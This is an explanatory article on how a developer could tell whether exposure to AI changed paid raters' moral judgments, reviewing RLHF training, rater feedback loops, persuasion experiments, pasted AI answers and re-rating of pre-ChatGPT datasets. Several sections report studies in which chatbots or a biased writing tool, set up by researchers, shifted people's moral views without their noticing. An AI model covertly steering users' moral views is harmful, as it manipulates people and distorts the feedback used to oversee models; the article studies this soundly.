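# How to tell whether AI exposure changed raters' moral judgments

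## Why a change in ratings does not reveal its cause

Developers of AI language models pay people, called *raters*, to make moral judgments. Raters read short descriptions of conduct and mark each one acceptable or not, or compare a model's answers and pick the better one. Developers use the results to train the next model or test the current one. Many raters now have *AI exposure*, which means any contact with AI output that could affect their judgment, whether they use a chatbot, rate its answers, or encounter its output through other people and the media.

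When raters' judgments shift over several years, the ratings look the same whether people changed their minds on their own or AI influenced them. The cause matters to a developer training a model on the new ratings. If people changed their minds on their own, the model keeps up with them, but if AI changed their minds, the developer is partly training the model on the influence of earlier models.

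### How moral ratings reach a model

The most direct use of moral judgments is to train a model to reproduce them. Delphi, described in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), gives a moral verdict on a situation that a user types in. According to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), its developers trained it on 1.7 million examples of people's judgments about everyday situations, compiled from five existing datasets.

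General-purpose chatbots absorb moral judgment less directly, through people's choices between answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early model built to follow instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, using a test that screened for, among other things, skill at spotting potentially harmful outputs. The contractors wrote sample answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings. It gives every answer a score, and the gap between two scores represents the log odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other. Finally, an algorithm adjusted the language model so that its answers earned higher scores. A rater's moral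 views enter the training whenever a ranking depends on whether an answer should have refused, warned or made excuses for someone. Ouyang and colleagues state that the procedure fits the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and OpenAI's own researchers, and they do not claim that it captures human values in general.

Anthropic still uses paid crowd workers for jobs including preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It also trains its models towards a written constitution that states the values it wants them to follow, so ratings are one of several influences on the models.

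### How the loop closes

Suppose a chatbot tends to treat white lies as harmless, and some of its users come to agree. A few of those users work as raters and now prefer answers that excuse white lies. The next model learns from their preferences and gives the same advice to more people.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to two mistaken assumptions. Developers treat preference data as an independent source, although the model helped to shape it, and users treat the model as an outside opinion, although it learned from people like them. The users' opinion therefore counts twice, once as their own and once as advice that seems to confirm it. The paper examines this idea with a formal model and a study of chat logs. Experiments also support the claim that a model can influence people's moral views. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*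 (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) and *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) both report lasting shifts, though the researchers had set up the chatbots to push in a chosen direction.

Raters can come under this influence through the job itself, even if they don't use chatbots in their free time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives figures from a risk report that Anthropic published that August. From May 2025 to April 2026, roughly 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges on the company's human feedback platforms, or about 2,700 per person. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Ordinary users can also contribute to training, since Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists feedback, bug reports and data that users have explicitly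 permitted it to use as possible training data.

Model testing can also create a feedback loop. Researchers often build the answer key for a subjective task from human labels, and some let the labellers see a model's suggestions first. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) examines how this affects models' measured performance on the same task. If the labellers lean towards the suggestions, the model that made them can score well partly because its own suggestions influenced the key.

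### The question as a comparison

A model's influence on raters is hard to isolate even when the model is part of the rating process. For *MM-SCALE* (2026), a dataset of moral judgments, raters scored how acceptable an action was on a five-point scale. Whenever a model's score differed from the rater's by at least one point, the software asked the rater to confirm. It did so for 5,284 of 21,977 scenarios, and raters changed their score in 366 of those 5,284 (6.9%). The model did not necessarily cause all 366 changes, because people revise some of their answers whenever they are asked to look again. Measuring how many they revise for that reason would require giving raters the same request at random.

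The developer faces the same problem over a period of years. In an invented example, a developer had raters judge 400 moral cases in 2021, and on average 40% of the raters called a case "acceptable". In 2026 the average for the same cases was 48%. The 2021 ratings can serve as a baseline because they predate 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and chatbots began to come into wide use.

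Did AI cause the 8-point rise? The question asks for a comparison between the ratings that the developer has and ratings that do not exist. The *counterfactual* is what the same raters would have judged had they not been exposed to AI. *Organic change* is the change in moral judgment that would have happened without AI. Two further things can move an average without moving anyone's opinion: the form may stop recording what it used to record (measurement change), or different people may be filling it in (composition change). Together they give

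total change = organic change + AI effect + measurement change + composition change

The sum is exact if one defines its parts with care. Consider the people who rated in 2026. Let *J* be the percentage of "acceptable" verdicts they would give on the 2021 form if every one of them answered from their own judgment. Let *N* be the percentage they would give on the same terms with no AI exposure, which is the counterfactual. Let *B* be the percentage that these same people would have given back in 2021. Then

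48 − 40 = (48 − *J*) + (*J* − *N*) + (*N* − *B*) + (*B* − 40)

where the brackets hold, in order, measurement change, the AI effect, organic change and composition change. The developer knows only the 48 and the 40. It could get close to *J* by giving the old form to its raters under supervision, and it has something like *B* for anyone who happened to rate in both years. For a rater who already has AI exposure, nobody can observe *N*. The developer can only estimate it.

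Any of the bracketed terms may be negative. If moral opinion was growing stricter, so that organic change was −4 points, and nothing else changed, the AI effect would be 12 points, more than the whole observed rise. For the same reason, a developer whose average stayed at 40% could not conclude that AI had no effect.

### Four explanations for the same eight points

At least four explanations fit the example: AI changed raters' minds, something else changed their minds, raters pasted in AI answers without changing their minds, or the pool of raters or the task changed. The table lists changes in the pool and changes in the task separately. Its figures, like the example, are hypothetical, and each row alone is enough to raise the average from 40% to 48%.

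| What happened | Figures that produce the rise | Part of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| AI changed raters' minds | Half the raters use chatbots and go from 40% to 56%; the rest stay at 40% | AI effect |
| Raters changed their minds for other reasons | All raters go from 40% to 48%, and would have done so without AI | Organic change |
| Raters pasted AI answers | 40% of raters copy a chatbot that accepts 60% of the cases; the rest stay at 40% | Measurement change |
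| The pool changed | Strict raters, who accept 30%, shrink from half the pool to a tenth; lenient raters, who accept 50%, make up the rest | Composition change |
| The task changed | The 2021 form had an "it depends" button that drew 16% of answers; once it is gone, half of those become "acceptable" | Measurement change |

The spread of chatbots between the two rounds of rating is weak evidence that AI changed the ratings. Wars, elections and court rulings also happened in that time, and the raters aged five years.

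Moral judgments also change without exposure to AI. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated the same six pairs in every session. They analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions over a span of up to two weeks. On average, these people changed their answer to the same pair around 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. This shows that people hold many such judgments loosely, but it doesn't prove that average judgments drift over years, because reversals in both directions can cancel out. The researchers also couldn't tell from the choices why people changed. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on, which might mean that they had worked out what mattered to them, or that they were tired.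 Two averages taken five years apart can't settle the cause either, since they provide less detail than 60 choices per session from the same person.

Pasted AI answers are awkward to classify because AI changes the ratings without changing anyone's moral views. They belong under measurement change, since the form records a chatbot's verdict under a rater's name. A developer can discard any pasted answers it finds, but this does not undo a real change in a rater's views. Pasted answers are also hard to detect. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from online workers, 44 reported seeing answers written by AI. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the less experienced researchers had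 missed it. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that reliably telling human answers from AI-assisted ones is not yet feasible, even with written text. A moral rating is often just a click, which provides less evidence of AI use.

Recruiting raters from a different pool can change how many of them copy answers from AI. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, two online marketplaces for small paid tasks. They found signs of AI use among under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm which answers AI had written, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is very large. A developer that switched from one marketplace to the other between 2021 and 2026 would have changed both who its raters were and how many of them pasted AI answers, and the 8-point rise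 would reflect both changes.

Ratings can also change because the task changed. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. They also stopped asking whether an output was "potentially harmful", because the question required too much speculation about how people would use the output. A difference between the two sets of ratings could therefore reflect the new instructions rather than a change in the raters' moral judgments.

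Ratings may drift even when the instructions stay the same. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, studied three people who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement was 0.98 for tweets that the annotators labelled within a minute of one another and 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. The study measured sentiment rather than moral judgment, and lower agreement does not necessarily shift the average rating in either direction. Still, it would be rash to assume that a rating form measures judgments consistently over time.

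### What the available comparisons supply

Several of these causes probably operated at once, and a developer needs more than one comparison to separate them. Datasets from before ChatGPT provide a baseline, and having raters judge the same cases again, unchanged, rules out changes in the task. The change among raters with less AI exposure approximates organic change, provided that both groups would otherwise have moved alike and that AI has not influenced the less exposed group through other people. Comparing ratings from the same people over time removes composition change, because the group stays the same. Long-running surveys that have used the same moral questions since well before chatbots existed show how fast and in which direction public opinion was already moving, and so how much of the 8-point change a developer should have expected anyway.

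## What experiments show about AI's effect on moral judgment

Researchers can approximate the comparison the developer lacks by randomly assigning people to groups, having one group talk to a chatbot, and comparing the groups' moral judgments afterwards. Because the assignment is random, the other group's judgments show roughly how the first group would have judged without the chatbot. These experiments give a developer an idea of how large a shift to look for, in which direction, and how long it might last.

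### Advice on the trolley problem

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl collected their data within a month of ChatGPT's release. They asked the chatbot several times, in different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They kept three answers of each kind and showed one to each of 1,851 US residents, who then judged a version of the trolley problem, a standard thought experiment in ethics. In the "switch" version, diverting a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. In the "bridge" version, the five survive only if someone pushes a large stranger onto the track, an act most people reject.

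In both versions, people found the sacrifice more acceptable after reading advice in favour of it than after reading advice against it. In the bridge version, the advice changed which verdict most people gave. Half the participants read that the advice came from a chatbot and half that it came from "a moral advisor", but this made little difference.

Every group in the experiment read advice, so it measures the gap between opposite pieces of advice, not how far either one moved people from their own view. The results also cover only 767 of the 1,851 participants, the 41% who could correctly name both the advisor and the advice. The researchers registered this exclusion rule in advance, but people who remember advice probably paid more attention to it, so the effect on all readers may be smaller.

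Later work supports the basic finding, with limits. The same three researchers report in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) that the advice shifts people's judgments even without a justification. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran two studies with 1,925 people in total and found that ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's. People resisted the advice on some decisions, particularly those rooted in negative emotions. A developer should therefore not expect AI to shift judgments equally across all 400 cases in the invented example.

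### How large the shifts are

Experiments use different rating scales, so researchers often convert their results into a common measure, the effect size *d*:

*d* = (average of one group − average of the other group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how widely individual scores spread around their average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the higher group scores above 69% of the lower group when *d* is 0.5, and above 82% when *d* is 0.9.

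Lyu and colleagues prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o to argue either from moral rules or from consequences. They measured people's own leanings with 20 dilemmas, each describing a harmful act. In ten, the act does enough good that someone who judges by consequences would accept it, while someone who judges by rules would reject it. In the other ten, it does too little good, so both would reject it. Comparing a person's answers across the two sets gives separate scores for judging by rules and judging by consequences.

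In the first study, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone. A week later, each person discussed every dilemma with one of the two chatbots before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the same dilemmas alone. Immediately after the discussions, people who talked to the rule-based chatbot averaged 0.60 on the rule score, and those who talked to the other chatbot averaged −0.30. The standard deviation was about 1, so the gap of 0.90 points gives a *d* of 0.90. On the consequences score, the gap was 0.98 in the other direction.

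Two weeks later the gaps had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73. Relative to their own group's starting point, people kept about 72% of the rise in the rule score and 81% of the rise in the consequences score.

This study had no group without AI, so it can't show directly how much judging the same cases three times would have changed people's answers by itself. Repetition probably had little effect, since each chatbot raised the score it argued for and left the other roughly where it was. Reusing the dilemmas is a more serious problem for the follow-up two weeks later. Participants had discussed each dilemma at length and then committed to a verdict, so some may have remembered the verdict without having adopted the principle behind it. The researchers also excluded the 34 of 160 recruits who did not complete all three rounds.

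A second study, with 274 people, did include a group that judged the dilemmas without AI. Compared with that group, the rule-based chatbot raised the rule score by *d* = 0.77 and the other chatbot raised the consequences score by *d* = 0.67. These figures are the better estimate of how much a persuasive chatbot can shift moral judgments in one sitting, but the researchers did not retest these participants later.

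The researchers asked participants about 11 public policies that the chatbots had not been told to discuss, including compulsory organ donation and restrictions on gun ownership. People whose rule score had risen tended to be less willing to vote for each of them. A higher consequences score had no such effect. The researchers inferred these links from a statistical model of how the chatbots affected policy views by changing people's moral leanings, which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison between groups. If the links are real, AI could change raters' verdicts on cases they never discussed with it.

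### Five-minute conversations and regression to the mean

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. After each rating, participants spent five minutes with a chatbot. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating. For the other four, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants then rated the act again, and 47 of them rated all eight once more about two weeks later.

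The chatbot argued for leniency if a participant's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot chose between the two at random. Ratings that started high fell from an average of 7.48 to 6.98 right after the chat and to 6.81 two weeks later. Ratings that started low rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67, though those averages came from only 26 people. Average ratings barely changed after the unrelated chats.

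This design invites *regression to the mean*, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. A rating partly reflects a person's settled view and partly chance, such as a hurried reading or a bad mood. Someone who gives an unusually low rating will probably give a higher one next time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. In the simplest case,

expected second rating = average + *r* × (first rating − average)

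where *r* is the correlation between ratings that the same people give on two occasions. Suppose the average is 5.5 and *r* is 0.7, a value assumed here for illustration. A first rating of 7.5 would then lead one to expect 6.9 the next time, and a first rating of 3.2 would lead one to expect 3.9. On these assumptions, regression alone would produce most of the fall that the researchers saw after two weeks and nearly half of the rise.

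The main analysis combines high and low ratings from the unrelated chats. When the high ratings drift down and the low ones drift up, the average stays the same, so these chats do not control for the drift. Teng and colleagues therefore split these control ratings into those above 5 and those below 5. Five minutes after the first rating, neither group had changed significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had targeted had. This is good evidence of an immediate effect.

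The researchers' evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Between the second and third ratings, the high control ratings fell, as regression to the mean predicts, while the high ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. The researchers concluded that persuasion had lasted. But if the control ratings were falling toward the ones the chatbot had lowered, part of the original gap had closed. Comparing the change from the first rating to the third in both sets would show how much of the gap remained.

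The paper gives its largest effect size at follow-up as 2.069 in the abstract but 2.269 in the main text. Dividing the rise from 3.19 to 4.67 by the usual pooled standard deviation, calculated from the paper's figures, gives only about 0.95. That is still large, but it comes from 26 people and may partly reflect regression to the mean.

Participants also rated how much punishment each person deserved. The chatbot's effect on these ratings was small and inconsistent, perhaps because the researchers had instructed it to change only the immorality ratings. A developer could therefore find an AI effect when it asks raters whether an act is wrong but not when it asks how much punishment the person deserves.

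### A chatbot that does not try to persuade

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) studied chatbots in conditions closer to ordinary use, without secret instructions to change people's morals. They assigned 150 US adults to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, each prompted to act as a "thinking partner" that helps a person reason without recommending anything. Another 50 people read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations and could not reply to it.

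Every participant worked through three real dilemmas posted on Reddit, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner would rather stay. For each dilemma, they wrote advice and then filled in a questionnaire about their values. The AI appeared only with the second dilemma. The researchers calculated how much weight each person gave to personal goals, such as achievement and independence, compared with social ones, such as tradition and care for others.

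After talking with a chatbot, people gave more weight to personal goals than the reading group did, by *d* = 0.37 with Gemini, 0.46 with Claude and 0.51 with ChatGPT. The differences between the three models were too small to distinguish from chance. After participants completed the third dilemma without AI, the gap between each chatbot group and the reading group was close to zero.

The size of the immediate shift is surprising, since the prompt named no values and instructed the models not to take sides. A model may be able to influence someone just through which considerations it raises and how much it says about each. But the conversations took several minutes longer than reading the summary, so some of the effect may come from the extra time spent thinking. The comparison might also understate AI's influence, because the reading group saw AI-written text too.

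The study's main limitation for the developer is that the researchers measured people's values but did not score which option they recommended. Someone who cares slightly more about achievement after a conversation may still give the same answer about the job.

### Influence that people do not notice

The experiments suggest that if a developer asked raters whether AI had affected their judgments, the answers would be unreliable.

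Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a study by Mor Naaman of Cornell University and his team, published in March 2026. Across two experiments, more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some received suggestions from an AI writing tool that the researchers had biased towards one side. Afterwards, their views were almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote without it. The shift also appeared among people who accepted none of the suggestions. Roughly three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". A disclaimer like the usual warning that a chatbot can make mistakes did little to reduce the shift.

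Krügel and colleagues tested self-knowledge more directly by asking people whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80% said they would. Because the researchers had assigned the advice at random, they could check these answers across groups, though not for any one person. If the answers were accurate, the judgments that people believed they would have made without advice should have been about the same whichever advice they had read. Instead, people who had read advice for the sacrifice were more likely to say that they would have favoured the sacrifice anyway. In three of four comparisons, this gap was no smaller than the gap in their actual judgments. Participants were less confident about others, and only 67% thought that the other participants would have made the same judgment without advice.

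The difficulty is that the question asks a rater to supply the counterfactual with a mind that the advice may already have changed.

Asking raters what they think of AI doesn't help much either. Teng and colleagues' participants found the persuasive chatbot and the neutral one about equally likeable and convincing. The researchers inferred that participants had not noticed the attempt to influence them, but a person can notice such an attempt and still like the chatbot. Rahman and colleagues collected seven ratings of the AI, including its intelligence and trustworthiness, but could not reliably use them to predict whose values had shifted. In Ikeda's studies, trust in AI was unrelated to how far people followed its advice, but people who worried more about being wrong followed it more.

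### Why some effects lasted and others faded

The reported effects lasted two weeks in two of these experiments and disappeared within a single session in another. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict.

| Study | What the AI did | Later test | *d* at once | *d* later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues, first study | Argued for rules or for consequences | Same dilemmas, two weeks later | 0.90 and 0.98 | 0.53 and 0.73 |
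| Teng and colleagues | Argued against the person's first rating | Same acts, two weeks later | 0.74 to 1.58, as reported | 1.04 to 2.27, as reported |
| Rahman and colleagues | Helped the person think, without recommending | New dilemma and new questions, same session | 0.37 to 0.51 | Near zero |

The most important difference between the studies may be what people were asked about in the later test. In both studies that found lasting effects, people returned to cases they had already argued about with a chatbot, so they could rely on arguments they remembered or repeat their last answer. Rahman and colleagues used a new dilemma and different questions, so participants had no earlier answer to repeat.

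The studies also measured different things. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a conversation brings certain values to mind for a while, whereas a person's deeper priorities change over years. That would explain why their participants' values later returned to normal. A changed verdict on a particular case might last longer because a person can learn a new argument about it and keep finding it convincing. But Rahman and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment, without AI, in which a 30-minute exercise designed to change people's values still had a detectable effect four weeks later. The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer than those of incidental influence.

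Since the experiments differ in all these respects at once, they can't show which one matters. A better test would have some people talk to a persuasive chatbot and others to an ordinary one, then give everyone both old and new cases two weeks later.

The answer would affect what the developer in the example should look for. Its raters have probably never discussed the 400 cases with a chatbot, so effects that depend on remembering a particular conversation would not show up in their ratings. Effects that fade within minutes could still matter if raters use AI while they work. Someone who reads and judges chatbot answers all day may be influenced again before the previous effect wears off, and their ratings would then show a steady shift even though no single conversation had a lasting effect.

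### From one conversation to years of use

These experiments involve little exposure to AI and follow participants for about two weeks at most, so they don't measure what years of ordinary chatbot use do to moral judgment. Participants in Lyu and colleagues' first study had about 49 exchanges each with the chatbot, while the workers on Anthropic's feedback platforms averaged about 2,700 in a year.

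Multiplying the effect of one conversation by the number of conversations doesn't give a reliable estimate of their total effect. Repeated influence might accumulate, or it might level off once a person has heard the arguments. It could also change direction, because developers keep replacing their models. According to *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas put more weight on consequences from one version to the next. A rater who asked both versions about those dilemmas would have received different advice.

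The comparison groups had also been exposed to AI. Teng and colleagues' participants had already used generative AI for an average of almost 26 months. Any effect of that use on their views was already present in their first ratings, so the experiment measured only the effect of five more minutes.

In some experiments, the AI also disagrees with participants more often than it may in everyday use. Teng and colleagues' chatbot always opposed the participant's first rating, unless that rating was exactly 5. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) likewise used answers intended to mostly contradict participants' moral views. A chatbot that agrees with its user is less likely to change the user's verdict, though it may make the user more confident.

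For these reasons, the effect on working raters could be much smaller than in the experiments, but it could still explain the developer's result. In a simple model, raters' leniency towards a case follows a bell curve, and everyone above a certain point answers "acceptable". If 40% accept the case at first, making every rater 0.2 standard deviations more lenient raises acceptance to 48%. A shift of 0.4, within the range that Rahman and colleagues found for values, raises it to 56%. If only half the raters shifted that far and the rest did not change, overall acceptance would again be 48%.

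This conversion is rough because the experiments averaged each person's answers over several questions. Averaging removes some of the chance variation in single answers, so a given shift is larger in standard deviations. The same *d* would therefore mean a smaller change in the percentage of "acceptable" verdicts.

Smaller effects also require far more raters. If AI caused only 2 of the 8 points, *d* would be about 0.05 on the same assumptions. A developer comparing two groups needs about 400 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.2, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting a *d* of 0.05 takes about 6,300 in each. Asking the same people before and after AI exposure can reduce these numbers considerably, because each person's earlier answers account for much of the difference between people.

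Even with a very large sample, a comparison of averages could miss an influence that moves raters in opposite directions. The chatbot in Teng and colleagues' experiment made strict ratings more lenient and lenient ratings stricter. If ordinary chatbots did the same to the developer's raters, many raters could change their verdicts while the average stayed at 40%. To detect this, the developer would have to check whether raters had become more alike and look at strict and lenient raters separately. It would also need a control group to estimate how much of their movement was regression to the mean.

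## Confirming the change by re-rating cases from before chatbots

The experiments show that AI can change moral judgments, but not that it changed those of the raters in the invented example. Part of the 8-point rise in their average may come from a different form or a different mix of raters. The developer can remove much of both effects by having comparable people judge the same cases on the original form. Re-rating can't separate organic change from the AI effect, but the rise that remains is the two combined.

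### The procedure

The developer first chooses a baseline dataset and recovers everything its raters saw, because the percentage of "acceptable" verdicts depends on the wording of the question, the answer options, the instructions, and whether raters could skip a case. The developer also needs to know the raters' age, sex, country and education, and which marketplace supplied them. If individual records are gone, totals for the whole pool are enough. If the developer has to guess any of these details, the new ratings may differ from the old ones for reasons it can't correct for.

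The developer reuses old cases from this dataset, unchanged, as *anchor items*. It should use all the cases or draw them at random. If it picked only the cases that few raters accepted in 2021, regression to the mean would raise their scores in 2026 even if nobody's views had changed.

Raters then judge the anchor items mixed in with new cases, without knowing which are old. Someone who recognises a consistency test may answer more carefully or try to recall an earlier answer. This risk matters most for people who also rated in 2021. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave people the same dilemmas a week apart and renamed the characters so that fewer would notice. The names don't need changing for raters who have never seen the cases. The developer should leave clumsy wording alone, because correcting it could change the verdict.

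Raters should work without AI, ideally under supervision, because re-rating can't distinguish a pasted verdict from a changed mind. Finally, the developer reweights the new ratings to match the 2021 pool and compares the two years case by case:

change = average over all cases of (2026 percentage − 2021 percentage)

Comparing each case with itself keeps differences between cases out of the result.

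### Which old datasets could serve

A developer with no ratings of its own from before ChatGPT could turn to public datasets. Six are obvious candidates.

Moral Machine is a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Scruples contains anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and 10,000 pairs of actions. Paid workers chose the less ethical action from each pair. ETHICS is a set of test cases about justice, duty, common sense and other moral ideas. For Social Chemistry 101, workers wrote short rules of conduct and rated the behaviour each rule described. The Commonsense Norm Bank contains the judgments that developers used to train Delphi. For Anthropic's 2022 preference data, workers chose which of two answers from an AI assistant they preferred.

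| Dataset | Date | Who judged | Form of the judgment | Rater data released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | Online from 2016, published 2018 | Volunteers around the world | One of two outcomes | Country; age, politics and more for those who filled in a survey |
| Scruples | Published 2020 | Reddit users (anecdotes), paid workers (pairs) | Who was in the wrong; the less ethical of two actions | No demographics |
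| ETHICS | Published 2020 | Paid workers, Reddit users for longer cases | Mostly a choice of two labels | None |
| Social Chemistry 101 | Published 2020 | Paid workers | Several scales, including very bad to very good | Anonymous worker codes |
| Commonsense Norm Bank | Compiled 2021 | The raters of its source datasets | Verdicts converted to a common format | None |
| Anthropic preference data | Published 2022 | Paid workers | The better of two answers | None |

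All six datasets contain judgments from before ChatGPT's release. Some similar datasets came later. One is MoralChoice, which Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) used in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* It has 680 ambiguous scenarios and 687 clear ones, but it dates from 2023, so its human labels can't serve as a baseline here.

Moral Machine has the best records of who answered, but its visitors volunteered out of curiosity, so paid raters might judge differently for reasons unrelated to the time that has passed. The Reddit verdicts in Scruples also come from volunteers, who could read one another's comments before voting.

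ETHICS has a different weakness because it was filtered for cases on which people strongly agreed. That makes sense for testing a model, but it leaves little room for judgments to shift. Under the bell-curve model from the previous section, a shift that raises acceptance of a contested case from 40% to 48% would raise acceptance of a case at 2% to only about 3%. Clear cases are more useful for checking that raters are paying attention.

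Most rules in Social Chemistry 101 have a rating from only one worker, so most cases have no percentage to compare. The Norm Bank includes material from Scruples, ETHICS and Social Chemistry 101, so a developer that found the same shift in the Norm Bank and in Scruples would partly be counting the same evidence twice.

Anthropic's data comes closest to the work raters do today, and it meets the date requirement. But the workers produced it by talking to an AI assistant and judging its answers, which exposed them to AI. As a baseline, it could show what has changed since early 2022, but not how people judged before they had used a chatbot.

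The pairs in Scruples are probably the best public substitute, since paid workers judged them and many of the choices are hard. But only five workers judged each pair, so one different answer moves a pair's result by 20 percentage points. Scruples also lacks the workers' demographics, so the developer couldn't reweight its new raters to match the old ones. If the developer has its own ratings from 2021, those are more useful than any public dataset.

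### Models have learned from old cases, and the cases age

AI models besides Delphi have probably trained on much of this public material. Keswani and colleagues note that developers have used Moral Machine and ETHICS to build and evaluate models. Companies that train models on large amounts of web text are also likely to include Reddit arguments and their verdicts.

A rater who pastes an old case into a chatbot may get back the verdict that people gave in 2020. The copied answer would then match the baseline and could hide a change in the rater's own opinion. But copied answers won't always match. Shaw and colleagues found that an emotionally charged but irrelevant passage placed before a case could change a model's choice. In clear-cut cases, one small model's probability of choosing the action that followed a moral rule fell by more than 30% on average after unpleasant passages. A rater's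 copied verdict could therefore depend on what else was in the chat.

Unpublished cases avoid this problem only if the developer has kept them out of its training data. If the developer trained a model on its 400 cases from 2021, a rater who asks that model about one of them may get the 2021 verdict back.

Raters may also judge an old case differently because the world has changed since it was written. For example, a case from 2019 might describe someone who goes to the office with a bad cough because a deadline is near. After the COVID-19 pandemic, more raters might call this unacceptable. They may hold the same principle, that people shouldn't put colleagues at risk, but see a greater risk. The developer would then record a stricter moral judgment, even though the change was in the raters' beliefs about disease.

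This is a particular problem for short cases, because a rater who reads only one line has to imagine the circumstances and will probably imagine present-day ones. The Norm Bank items that Shaw and colleagues used averaged 57 characters, compared with 2,158 for their Reddit dilemmas. A long anecdote gives more of the circumstances, but it also mentions more prices, laws and gadgets that can go out of date.

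A rewritten case is no longer an anchor item, so updating outdated cases doesn't solve the problem. Instead, a few people who haven't seen the new ratings could mark every case whose relevant facts have changed. The developer can then calculate the result with and without those cases. If the two results differ a lot, the developer could give some raters the original cases and others updated versions to see how much the outdated details affect the ratings.

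### How often people disagree with themselves

Raters sometimes give different answers to the same case when nothing relevant has changed. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a way to describe this. In simplified form, for one rater judging one case on one occasion,

rating = shared view of the case + this rater's own departure from it + momentary error

If each rater judges a case only once, the developer can't tell whether an unusual rating reflects the rater's own view or a momentary error. A second rating from the same person helps to distinguish the two. For this reason, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Consistency is Key* that researchers who collect language labels should report how well annotators agree with themselves as well as with one another.

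Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong measured this agreement for moral judgments. They asked 288 people to judge six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five, and asked them again six to eight days later. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not". The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. On the average dilemma, 49% of people changed their rating and 14% crossed the midpoint, from favouring the act to opposing it or the reverse. Another 11% moved to or from the midpoint. Over half of the participants (54%) crossed the midpoint on at least one dilemma.

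Most of these changes don't seem to have come from careful thought. When 241 participants judged the dilemmas a third time, those who had changed a rating before had about three times the odds of changing it again. Someone who had found a good reason to change would more likely have kept the new answer. Only 16% said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and some of these people had not changed their ratings.

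Rehren found in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* that judgments of dilemmas about killing one to save five were about as stable as answers to two general questionnaires about morality, which suggests that such dilemmas are not unusually hard to judge consistently.

How much people vary depends on the case. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They defined stability as the share of times a person chose the patient they favored more often. In the larger of their two studies, with 52 people, stability was 99% or higher for the three clear cases and 86–88% for the three contested ones. In the smaller study, with 19 people, it was 90–95% for the cases meant to be contested. By these figures, people departed from their usual answer in contested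 cases about 5–14% of the time, somewhat below the 10–18% given in the paper's abstract.

Those percentages aren't directly comparable with the 14% who crossed the midpoint in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, because that figure compares two particular sittings. If a person gives their usual answer 86% of the time, independently on each occasion, two of their answers will differ with probability

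2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.24

So a stability of 86%, which sounds high, means that this person contradicts themselves about a quarter of the time.

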